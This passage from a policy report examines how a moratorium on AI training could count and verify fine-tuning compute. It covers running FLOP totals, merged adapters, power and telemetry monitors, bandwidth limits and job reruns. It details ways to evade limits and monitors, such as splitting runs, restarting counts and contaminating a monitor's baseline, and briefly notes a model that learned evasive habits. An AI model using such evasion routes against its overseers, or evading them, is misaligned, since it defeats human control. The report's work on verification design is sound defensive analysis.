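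Pistillo and Villalobos do not recommend counting all fine-tuning, because they consider it undesirable to count the work of aligning a model with human preferences and impractical to track so many small jobs. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Their 15 percent rule therefore exempts small amounts of fine-tuning, but it applies to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate", so a developer can't avoid it by splitting up the work.

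The nightly updates would take about five and a half years to reach 15 percent of the example model's training compute. The rule also assumes that extra training has the same effect in "multiple installments" as in one run. The scaling law behind the figure doesn't establish this. MIRI also notes that the text-prediction error the law uses is meaningless until researchers connect it to what a model can do in the real world.

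California later adopted a cumulative count. Its 2025 law on frontier models covers those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that total includes the initial training and any later fine-tuning or modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A model trained with 9.99 × 10^25 FLOP would come under the law after about 450 of the nightly updates. The example model, which started at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would take about 1,200 years to reach the threshold.

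| Cumulative limit | FLOP that updates could add to the example model | Nights to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP of updates | 10^22 | 45 |
| 10^23 FLOP of updates | 10^23 | 450 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos's 15 percent | 4.5 × 10^23 | 2,030 |
| SB 53's 10^26, including original training | 9.7 × 10^25 | 437,000 |

*California SB 53* (2025) is a useful precedent for what to count, but its threshold is far too high for a moratorium. The law targets catastrophic risks from the largest models, such as an AI system that evades its developer's control. In its findings, the California Legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may also pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and may require additional legislation.

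### Pausing and resuming a run

Adding up the compute of repeated updates makes sense only if their effects add up too. They do in the simplest case, where a single training run is paused and resumed. Engineers save checkpoints during long runs so that they can resume after a crash. If they restore the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data, a run on 450 billion tokens that pauses every morning and resumes every night gives the same model as an uninterrupted run, apart from small numerical differences.

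A per-run limit could miss a large training run that is split into small updates. If DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero in pieces the size of the nightly update, the training would have taken between 90 and 590 nights. None of the pieces would have needed approval, and the resulting model would have shown the same large improvement in competition mathematics.

### A series of merged adapters

A series of adapters is less obviously equivalent to one long run, because each adapter can make only a low-rank change. But the sum of several low-rank changes can have a higher rank:

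rank(X + Y) ≤ rank(X) + rank(Y)

If an operator merges a new rank-16 adapter into the model every night, the total change to an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix could reach full rank in as few as 512 nights. The rank may grow more slowly, since successive adapters may keep changing the matrix in the same directions.

In *ReLoRA*, Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023) tested whether training can work this way. They first trained all the weights as usual, then repeatedly trained an adapter, merged it into the model and reset it. They pre-trained models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, using rank-128 adapters for the main results. The table gives each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, so lower is better.

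| Method | 250 million parameters | 350 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 22.39 | 18.66 | 16.83 |
| Ordinary start, then one adapter | 22.86 | 19.73 | 18.23 |
| Ordinary start, then a series of merged adapters | 22.48 | 19.32 | 17.27 |

On the largest model, the series closed about two-thirds of the gap between a single adapter and full training. Its lead over the single adapter grew from 0.56 to 0.96 during the second half of training, so the benefit of merging accumulated. On the 350-million-parameter model, the series closed less than two-fifths of the gap.

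Merging alone did not help in tests on a model with 130 million parameters. Without an initial period of full training, a single adapter reached a perplexity of 34.17, and repeated merging left it at 34.25. The common optimizer Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, which push each new adapter in the same directions as the last. When Lialin and colleagues cleared most of these averages at each merge and briefly lowered the learning rate, perplexity fell to 29.77. Adding the initial full training lowered it to 25.04. Most of the overall gain came from that full training, since a single adapter that started the same way reached 25.46.

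A nightly series would meet these conditions fairly easily, because the provider's model has already had full training and a new job normally starts with a new optimizer. How often the updates are merged may matter more. Lialin and colleagues usually merged every 5,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens at the batch size for their largest model. When they merged about every 100 steps (80 million tokens) and reset the optimizer less often, that model's perplexity was worse, at 17.80 compared with 17.36 for the usual method at the same point. An update on 1 billion tokens falls between these two intervals.

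*Investigating ReLoRA* (2025) found less favorable results on models with 11 million and 66 million parameters. The method did worse than full training on text prediction and a grammar test, and the gap was wider for the larger model. The updates also concentrated on a few directions. The wider gap conflicts with Lialin and colleagues' claim that the method becomes more efficient as models grow, although the two studies mostly cover different sizes. Both studies cover pre-training of small models, so they are only indirect evidence about updates to a large finished one. They do show that a drafter can't assume that limiting each adapter's rank will also limit the rank of the total change.

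### Forgetting

A model can lose old abilities as it learns new ones, because both depend on the same weights. Zweiger and colleagues tested this with SEAL by updating a model on one passage after another. Its accuracy on earlier passages declined as the updates accumulated but did not collapse.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each night's update adds a gain g and erases a fraction f of the gains from earlier nights. After n nights, the total gain is

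G = g × [1 − (1 − f)^n] / f

With no forgetting, 450 nightly updates give 450 times the gain from one night, g. If each update erases a fraction f of the earlier gains, the total is 362g when f is 0.1 percent and 99g when f is 1 percent. At 1 percent, the total can never exceed 100g, so further updates would add almost nothing to it. Real gains vary from night to night, and nobody seems to have measured f over hundreds of updates to a large commercial model.

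An operator can also reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into each night's data. This uses some of the nightly compute but may preserve much more of the earlier progress. A regulator therefore can't rely on forgetting to limit the total progress from a series of updates.

A series of updates can also stall because there is little left to learn. DeepSeek-R1's results suggest this, since its mathematics scores rose only slightly in the later stages of training. Its helpfulness still improved greatly once training rewarded it, so nightly updates that moved to a new subject each month might keep adding abilities long after updates on a single subject had stopped helping.

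### Updates from user traffic

Splitting the work into many rounds is part of reinforcement learning, because each round needs answers from the current version of the model. Cursor's updates work this way, and so did R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, though those steps all took place within a single run.

If the example site trained on 5 billion tokens every five hours, a rough guess at Cursor's scale, its total would pass 10^23 FLOP in about 19 days. Cursor's published results cover how users responded, but not how the model's general ability changed over months of updates. A long series of updates can also reinforce faults, such as the evasive habits Cursor's model learned.

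The evidence suggests that a series of updates comes close to one long training run when each update starts from the last one's weights and trains on either new material or fresh answers from the current model. It falls short when updates overwrite each other or repeat what the model already knows. An authority would struggle to predict which will happen, so the safer rule is to count the compute from every update and test whether it had much effect.

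### A running total for each version

The most direct remedy is to keep a running total. A lineage is a base model together with every later version and adapter derived from it, like a family tree. The authority would record the whole tree but calculate a separate total for each version:

total for a version = FLOP of its own update + FLOP of every update it descends from

The count starts when the moratorium does and excludes the base model's original training. The shared model would need approval after about 45 nights of updates and would reach the post-training limit after about 450. Inspectors from two governments could approve the updates in blocks of 10^22 FLOP, or about six weeks at a time, since requiring them to approve each night's update after the 45th would be unreasonable.

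After 450 nights, the provider could make no more updates of any kind, including safety patches. Reserving part of the total for patches would be sensible. The example patch uses about as much compute as three nightly updates, so reserving a tenth of the 10^23 FLOP would allow about 16 such patches.

A provider might try to restart the count by giving an updated model a new name. If the authority accepted this every 45 nights, the provider could reach 10^23 FLOP with ten "new" models without ever needing approval. Percentage limits have the same weakness. If a developer could add 15 percent to a model's compute, declare the result a new base model and repeat, the total would double after five rounds, since 1.15^5 ≈ 2.01.

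The rule should therefore let the count restart only if the developer returns to the original weights and gives up everything the updates added. Each new version would need a record with its own hash, its parent's hash and its total so far. The record should stay with the file when another company takes over the model. Williams and colleagues point out that downstream developers may lack information about the model they are modifying. Without the record, those developers couldn't tell how much of the allowance remained.

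A ban on restarting the count also has to cover models that are less obviously copies. Pistillo and Villalobos discuss model expansion, in which a developer builds a larger model from a smaller one and can save 20 to 76 percent of the compute. They also describe "reincarnation", in which developers use a previously trained reinforcement learning system to train a new one quickly. In both cases the new model benefits from the old one's training, so its count should include the old one's.

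The count should also include updates passed on through distillation. After 450 nights, the provider could have the updated model generate 1 billion tokens of answers and train the frozen original on them. This would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP and might transfer much of what the model had learned from the updates. The student's count should include the 10^23 FLOP added to the teacher since the moratorium began, but it can leave out the teacher's original training.

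### Time windows and limits on operators

A rolling window counts only recent updates. If the limit were 10^22 FLOP in any 30 days, the nightly updates would use 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP per window and could legally continue indefinitely. With a 365-day window, they would exceed the limit on the 46th night. The provider could comply by reducing each update to about 120 million tokens, but the updates would still total 10^23 FLOP after ten years.

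A window is useful alongside a running total but is a poor replacement for one. It limits the speed of change, which gives inspectors time to notice a problem, but it stops counting old updates whose effects may still be in the weights. That would be reasonable only if those effects faded about as fast as the updates dropped out of the window.

A cap per operator would stop a provider from dividing a series among several model names. The nightly updates would reach a cap of 10^22 FLOP after 45 nights. But two companies could avoid it by taking turns, each training the model for 45 nights and passing the weights to the other. Ten companies could give the model 10^23 FLOP of updates without any of them exceeding the cap.

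The cap would also restrict harmless activity. The personal assistant's nightly adapters for a million users would exceed it on the first night, although training each one takes only about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP.

| Limit of 10^22 FLOP | Nightly update of the shared model | Nightly adapters for a million users | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per run | Never reached | Never reached | Split the run |
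| Running total per version | After 45 nights | After about 1,800 years for any one user | Restart the count, unless the rule forbids it |
| Per version in any 30 days | Never reached | Never reached | Continue at a steady pace |
| Total per operator | After 45 nights | On the first night | Pass the model to another company |

### Private and merged adapters

The running total follows each line of descent separately, so it doesn't add the million users' adapters together. This is correct because one user's adapter doesn't make another's more capable. If the provider trained every adapter on top of the updated shared model, each adapter's total would include the shared model's. That is also correct, because each user would benefit from those updates.

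If the provider merges the adapters, however, the merged version descends from all of them, so its total should include the compute for each, with any shared ancestor counted only once. Without this rule, a provider could train 7,000 adapters of the hospital's size separately and combine them into one model without any total exceeding 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, even though training them all would take about 10^22 FLOP.

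The merged model might not be better. Charakorn and colleagues' generated adapters give some evidence that combining can work, since a model with five of them stacked could still find a number hidden in a text of 40,000 tokens. But the number was in only one part of the text, so the test shows that the adapters did not interfere much, without showing that they built on each other. They also came from a single hypernetwork, and adapters from unrelated customers are more likely to conflict because each customer's training ignored the others' changes. Averaging many adapters would also dilute the effect of each one.

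Counting the full compute may therefore overstate what a merged model gained. This error is acceptable because a provider can avoid it by not merging private adapters. If the provider instead pools its customers' data to train one shared adapter, the compute counts as it would for any other training run.

### Tests against the frozen original

Capability tests can show whether a series of updates has had an effect that the FLOP count doesn't predict. They should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original model, which the authority keeps unchanged. If they compared it only with the previous version, small gains could add up unnoticed.

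Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model answers about half correctly. If the testers draw a separate set of questions for each model, a difference between two scores has to exceed about 4.4 percentage points before they can be reasonably sure that it isn't chance:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.044

If the nightly updates raise the model's score by 1 point a month, comparing each month's version with the previous month's will usually miss the gain, even though the model will be 15 points better after 15 months. Comparing it with the original would probably reveal the gain by about the fifth or sixth month. Giving both models the same questions would reduce the error, but the small monthly gains could still be hard to detect.

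The authority also needs to retest the original model each time it tests an update. Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting might make an old model much better at an important test. If the authority used the new prompts only on the updated version, it would mistake their effect for an effect of training. Testing both models with the same prompts and tools avoids this mistake.

The draft gives the CTB only part of the authority it would need. Article XIII lets it require tests of models that developers create through "declared" training, but Article IV doesn't require anyone to declare a run below 10^22 FLOP. The stated purpose of the tests is to decide whether the agreement's limits need revision, and the article doesn't specify what happens to a model that has improved too much. A drafter should require a test after each block of updates and require the provider to return to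 the last acceptable version if the model fails. Reverting is easier after a series of updates than after one long run, because the provider has already saved and served the earlier versions.

The amount of improvement a moratorium should allow depends on its purpose. MIRI aims to prevent superintelligence rather than any advance beyond the current frontier, but it recommends keeping capabilities below that frontier as a precaution, because nobody knows where the danger begins. This would allow a model already at the frontier almost no general improvement over the frozen original. A weaker model could improve more before raising the same concern, so the authority would also need to compare it with the best models that existed when the moratorium began.

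MIRI warns that current evaluations may not reflect real-world performance or reveal everything a model can do. Testing also happens after training, when a dangerous model would already exist. With a test every 45 nights, the model could receive up to 10^22 FLOP of further training before anyone checked it, so a provider that wanted to make larger updates should have to test more often.

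## Checking that permitted fine-tuning stays within its limits

A running total is accurate only if the list of updates is complete and correct, so the inspector has to confirm that each declared job was what the operator said it was and that the chips did no other training. Under a total freeze, the inspector could check most of this by comparing hashes, but hashes don't show whether a change was permitted. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) accepts that a moratorium should permit some training, such as runs with small compute budgets, and notes that monitoring must then verify that only approved workloads run, which is harder than detecting training.

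### What a chip's activity reveals

Training and inference load a chip differently. The clearest difference is the optimizer update at the end of each training step, which mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws noticeably less power.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, looked for this pattern in the current supplied to one Nvidia H200, using a probe clamped around the chip's power cables that took 10 million readings a second. The chip ran 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three kinds of training, including LoRA. It also ran 25 workloads unrelated to AI. They used 930 five-second recordings to fit a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new ones. It distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on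 models that were not in its training examples. The operator can't forge the readings in software, but the inspector needs physical access to install the probe and probably has to keep staff on site.

Every recent Nvidia chip also reports its own power use, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, with up to eight chips in a machine. Their classifier identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy. When they tested it on a type of chip that was not in its training data, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate on undisguised work.

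This method adds almost no overhead and doesn't require access to a customer's data or the model's weights. But the operator's software passes on the readings, so the method needs hardware that prevents tampering, which is still an open problem. (Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft agreement depends on such monitoring.) *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores measurements that work without trusted firmware, though these mainly show how busy a chip is.

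The hardest case for both classifiers was adapter training that the operator had disguised, although Gargiulo and Kulp caught most of the missed cases with an extra rule.

Even a perfect classifier would only partly solve the problem under an allowance. Both classifiers are designed to tell whether a chip is training a model, and the correct answer is yes for both the hospital's adapter and the coding run. Neither study tested whether a classifier could tell one training job from another.

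### A monitor fitted only to permitted work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that detects departures from the operator's declaration. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. He fitted the monitor only to declared work, which was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The monitor scores each five-second window by how much it differs from the declared work and flags windows that score above a threshold. Kimpson set the threshold using separate recordings of declared work. The monitor raises an alarm when it flags three of five consecutive windows.

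On the test day, Kimpson embedded 192 training episodes, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, in declared inference. The recordings cut four episodes short, and the monitor detected the other 188 with a median delay of 3 seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of these began, but Kimpson counts them as detected because the monitor flagged few windows in the gaps between episodes. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

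The monitor therefore detected training without having seen any examples of it, which is useful to an inspector who can't predict how an operator might cheat. But an alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor also flagged computation unrelated to AI and a training run that discarded every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which prompts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. He did not test the disguised adapter training that was hard for the classifiers to detect.

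### How an allowance weakens the monitor

Kimpson also tested monitors whose record of permitted work was wrong. Omitting a workload from the record usually causes an obvious failure. For example, a monitor whose record contained only text generation was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle.

If the record contains training, the monitor can fail without warning. When Kimpson made training about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled inference. In a second test, with training as 7 percent of the recordings used to fit the monitor, the monitor flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run, though it still flagged all of a LoRA run. It raised no extra alarms on declared work in either test, so an inspector would have had no sign of the failure.

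Kimpson presents this as a way for an operator to sabotage the record. He doesn't discuss permitted fine-tuning, but his results suggest that an allowance could cause the same problem legally. If an operator may fine-tune on inference chips, fine-tuning is part of the declared work. Inspectors then have to decide whether to include it in the record:

- If they leave it out, every legal job sets off an alarm. The personal assistant's nightly adapters would keep the equivalent of about 170 chips in alarm around the clock, and inspectors would get used to accepting "permitted fine-tuning" as the explanation.
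- If they include it, the monitor treats some training as normal and may miss prohibited training that looks similar.

The LoRA result shows that the damage depends on the kind of training. A record that included only adapter training might leave the monitor able to detect full fine-tuning, but Kimpson did not test this. Even if it did, the protection would be limited, because whoever does the coding run could also train an adapter and would lose little by doing so.

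An operator could instead confine permitted fine-tuning to particular chips. Inspectors would monitor the remaining chips against a record that includes no training, and check the fine-tuning chips by other means. This should preserve most of the monitor's value if inspectors can be sure which chips are in each group and that no job moves between the groups. Fine-tuning could also be confined to separate sites, which would make the boundary easier to inspect. All training at the inference cluster would remain undeclared work, so the record there would never need to include it.

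Inspectors would still have to make sure the record was clean. Kimpson recommends that they witness the recording and spread it over several days, since a monitor using a record made in one session flagged 29 percent of ordinary text generation on other days. He also recommends running known training from time to time to check that the monitor flags it. In one case where a gap in the record had disabled the monitor, it flagged only 0.17 percent of known training, so a single check would have exposed the fault. Such a check isn't always enough, because in the test with 5 percent training, the monitor still flagged ordinary training but missed the hidden run.

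### From one chip to a data center

A false alarm rate that is tolerable on one chip could be unmanageable on thousands. One alarm per 8.8 hours on each of the example site's 10,000 chips would come to about 1,100 alarms an hour. The per-chip rate is uncertain, because Kimpson's test day included only 28 minutes of declared text generation. His 95 percent upper bound for that work is 6.3 alarms an hour per chip, or 63,000 an hour for the site. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of work that wasn't training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 300 of the site's chips at any moment.

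Inspectors could respond only when many chips raise alarms together. This would work well for large training runs, which use many chips, but it would make the system less sensitive to adapter jobs that use only one or two. It also assumes that false alarms on different chips are mostly independent, which neither study measured.

Another difficulty is that Kimpson recorded only one model, which has less than a two-hundredth of the example model's active parameters. A provider serving many models under varying loads would need every workload in the record. Rahman and Tajdari's evidence on scale is more encouraging. It includes training runs on models with up to 70 billion parameters, and their classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread across several chips, because traffic between the chips provided extra clues. But their evidence extends only to eight chips in one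 machine, far fewer than 10,000.

A single meter on the building's power supply would avoid the need for thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this in simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. When many chips train one model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Their detector follows this rhythm through changes in its speed. From five minutes of readings, it found at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

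The simulated site resembles one where some training is permitted. Its normal background included four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs, which together accounted for a tenth of the AI workload's peak power, and the researchers set the threshold with these runs present. This suggests that a meter can still detect a much larger run when some training is permitted, though the run they were looking for accounted for the other nine-tenths of peak power. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that the detector would also respond to permitted fine-tuning, and that it can't identify which run it has found or how large that run is. The detector would probably miss a small adapter job. When they measured a single A100 chip, the rhythm changed its power draw by only about 0.4 percent.

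| Study | Signal | Hardware | Work tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current | One H200 | 17 AI models and 25 other workloads | 97% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | Nine chip types, up to eight chips together | 162 workloads | 98.2% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Supply current | One H200 | One model with 168 million parameters | All 188 scored episodes caught |
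| Kimpson and colleagues | Building's power supply | Simulation | One large run over a background of small ones | At least 96% of undisguised runs found |

Inspectors can also use power readings to calculate an upper bound on how much computation a site could be hiding. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives such a bound without trying to identify the type of work. According to Kimpson, the bound becomes much tighter if the inspector can rerun the declared work. It would have to be very tight to rule out a hidden run of 10^23 FLOP at the example site, because that run would use only 0.08 percent of the site's yearly capacity.

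All these methods rely on training looking different from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to tell apart as they converge and as fine-tuning becomes more powerful. A model that takes gradient steps while it reads a document would be an extreme case, because serving it involves training.

### Why slow links don't stop small jobs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that large training runs need frequent transfers of large matrices between many chips. The draft agreement's limit on the speed of connections between chips relies on this.

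Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate what a bandwidth limit might be for a cluster divided into pods of 128 H100s, with fast links within each pod and slow links between pods. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in the usual way would require each pod to send and receive about 812 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. For inference, a pod mainly needs to receive tokens, which takes about 85 kilobytes a second, so training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

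Developers can reduce the bandwidth that training needs by compressing gradients and exchanging them less often. Even after allowing for a 10,000-fold saving, Scher and Thiergart find that training needs about 150 times as much bandwidth as inference. They suggest an illustrative limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second between pods.

A small adapter job can avoid this limit because it fits inside one pod. The next table shows how long one pod would take at 40 percent of its peak speed, without communicating with the other 77 pods at the example site. The times are calculated from the report's earlier assumptions.

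| Job or threshold | FLOP | Time in one pod |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital adapter | 1.5 × 10^18 | 30 seconds |
| Coding run | 1.9 × 10^21 | 10 hours |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 | 2.3 days |
| Post-training limit | 10^23 | 23 days |

The limit is still useful because it gives inspectors weeks instead of hours to notice a full fine-tuning run of 10^23 FLOP. Without it, the whole site could finish such a run in about seven hours. Smaller pods would give inspectors more time.

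Adapter training is also harder to slow down by limiting bandwidth when a job uses several pods, because the chips exchange gradients only for the weights they are training. At 125 kilobytes a second, a full set of gradients for the Llama model would take about 75 days to send. Gradients for an adapter with 1/256 as many weights would take seven hours, and for one with 3 million weights, 48 seconds. Reinforcement learning is even harder to restrict with a bandwidth limit, since much of the work is generating text, which can be sent quickly even over slow links. Scher and Thiergart warn that their limit might not slow training much if generating data made up most of the work.

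If fine-tuning takes place at a separate site, the limit also slows delivery. An adapter with 145 million weights would take about 39 minutes to reach a pod over the slow link. Scher and Thiergart suggest occasionally opening a faster connection, for example every 48 hours, so that operators can load models. Inspectors could check the hashes of new adapters at the same time. That schedule would suit the hospital, but the assistant's adapters would arrive every second night instead of every night.

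### Rerunning part of a declared job

Physical signals can help reveal undeclared training, but they can't confirm that a declared job used the stated data and settings. The inspector can check this by repeating part of the job and comparing the results.

Repeating a whole job and comparing the final weights would not be a reliable check. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, or even on the same hardware if the chip schedules the operations differently. In training, each step builds on the last, so the differences grow. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes two post-training runs with the same base model and random seed, whose losses matched for the first two steps and then diverged.

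Short segments are easier to compare. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that a few training steps can be reproduced, apart from rounding differences, if the operator has committed in advance to the starting weights and the order of the data. The operator can do this by giving the inspector hashes of its checkpoints during the job. The inspector later chooses some segments at random, obtains their checkpoints and data, and repeats the steps.

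*ReplayAudit* (2026) removed even the rounding differences by making the arithmetic fully deterministic. Its auditors reran 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched exactly. On the two smaller models, deterministic arithmetic changed accuracy by no more than about 0.01 percentage points compared with ordinary training. But *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems optimized for speed. The tests in *ReplayAudit* also used a fixed set of instructions and answers, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning, where the model writes new answers during training, would be as easy to rerun.

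*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the inspector's work by combining quick tests of the model's behavior during training with occasional reruns. Liu and Sharma tested the method on training runs for models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters.

How many segments to rerun depends on how much of the job the operator might have falsified. Suppose a job has 60 segments, as one of the runs in *ReplayAudit* did. If the operator used a different training file throughout, rerunning any one segment should expose the substitution. If it falsified only 6 segments, rerunning 10 at random would catch at least one of them about 68 percent of the time.

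A successful rerun shows that the declared job produced the declared weights, but not what other chips were doing or what the same chips did afterwards.

### A procedure for one job

No published procedure seems to cover a permitted fine-tuning job under a moratorium, but the methods above suggest one. It assumes that the job runs at a declared fine-tuning site. The hospital's adapter can serve as an example.

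Before the job starts, the provider files a declaration with the hash of the base model, the training method, the number of epochs, the number of trainable weights, the chips involved and the expected FLOP, including work done with frozen weights. The declaration also includes a hash of the hospital's training file. The inspector can later use this hash to confirm that nobody replaced the file, but can't read the notes from it. The declaration still reveals how much data the hospital has and when it is training a model. The provider could keep the hospital's name out of the record by giving each customer a code number.

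The authority then adds 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP to the new adapter's running total, and corrects the entry if the job takes more or less computation than declared. This step reveals little more about the customer, although over time the record would show how often the hospital retrains and which version of the model it uses. A competitor might find this useful, so the authority shouldn't publish individual customers' records.

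After the job, the authority decides at random whether to rerun parts of it. This step poses the greatest risk to confidentiality because the rerun needs the hospital's actual notes. Baker and colleagues propose doing this kind of analysis on small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. Scher and Thiergart say mutually trusted computing infrastructure would be hard to achieve. Even if such infrastructure existed, health privacy law might prevent the hospital from sending its notes there, and inspectors might have to secure a few chips at the provider's own site instead.

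Cryptographic proofs could eventually make it unnecessary to share the notes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that publishes a commitment to the dataset, digests of the starting and finished models, and a proof that connects them. A private mode hides the random seed used to select examples. But *OVIG* reports that current proof systems still require a lot of computation and are difficult to use for routine training of large models.

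Until such proofs become practical, sampling can protect most customers. If 1 percent of jobs were falsely declared, rerunning 300 jobs chosen at random would include at least one of them with about 95 percent probability:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

At a site that completed 6,000 jobs a week, this would expose the data of 5 percent of customers to the rerun process each week. Rerunning every segment of 300 jobs the size of the hospital's would take 16 H100s about 20 hours. The sample would be much less likely to include a single false job among thousands, so the authority should rerun part of every large job.

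The next step is to test the capabilities of the adapter and base model together. Scher and Thiergart identify two practical problems: making sure that testers receive the same model the provider will deploy, and keeping each side's secrets from the other. They suggest running the test in a protected area of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, but warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Capability testing is also immature, so a secure test could still miss a dangerous ability.

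The finished adapter can itself be confidential, because a rank-16 adapter for the example model has enough capacity to store the hospital's notes many times over, and a tester might be able to extract some of them. The authority should therefore test the model without keeping a copy of the adapter, and keep the scores instead of the answers. A test with 1,000 questions and 10,000 tokens per answer would take about 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or half the computation of the training job. That is small enough for the authority to test every adapter of this size, although a shorter test would be enough for most.

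If the adapter passes, the authority signs its hash and the provider can send it to the inference cluster. Inspectors then need to confirm that the file that arrives is the one they approved. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would hash the traffic into and out of a data center and give the inspector only the hashes. The operator would keep the data and produce selected pieces on request, for checking in a secure facility. If the operator had misreported 0.1 percent of its records, 3,200 random requests would reveal this with 96 percent probability.

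The device is still a design. It would record the arrival of an approved adapter, but it would not directly detect an adapter that someone trained and used inside the building. To find one, inspectors would also have to rerun some customers' requests and check that the approved weights produced the recorded answers. This would expose those customers' prompts, so the hospital would lose more privacy after release, possibly for as long as it used the service.

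The steps need a different order for the safety patch. Its training data describes a working method of getting dangerous instructions out of the model, and under the draft agreement the inspectors could come from a rival government. The provider could declare the patch with only a hash of the data, pass the capability test, and release the patch before the rerun. By the time inspectors saw the data, the provider's users would no longer have access to the faulty version. If the rerun showed that the provider had run a different job from the one it declared, the authority could withdraw its approval and order the provider to return to the previous version, with a filter in place until a new patch was ready.
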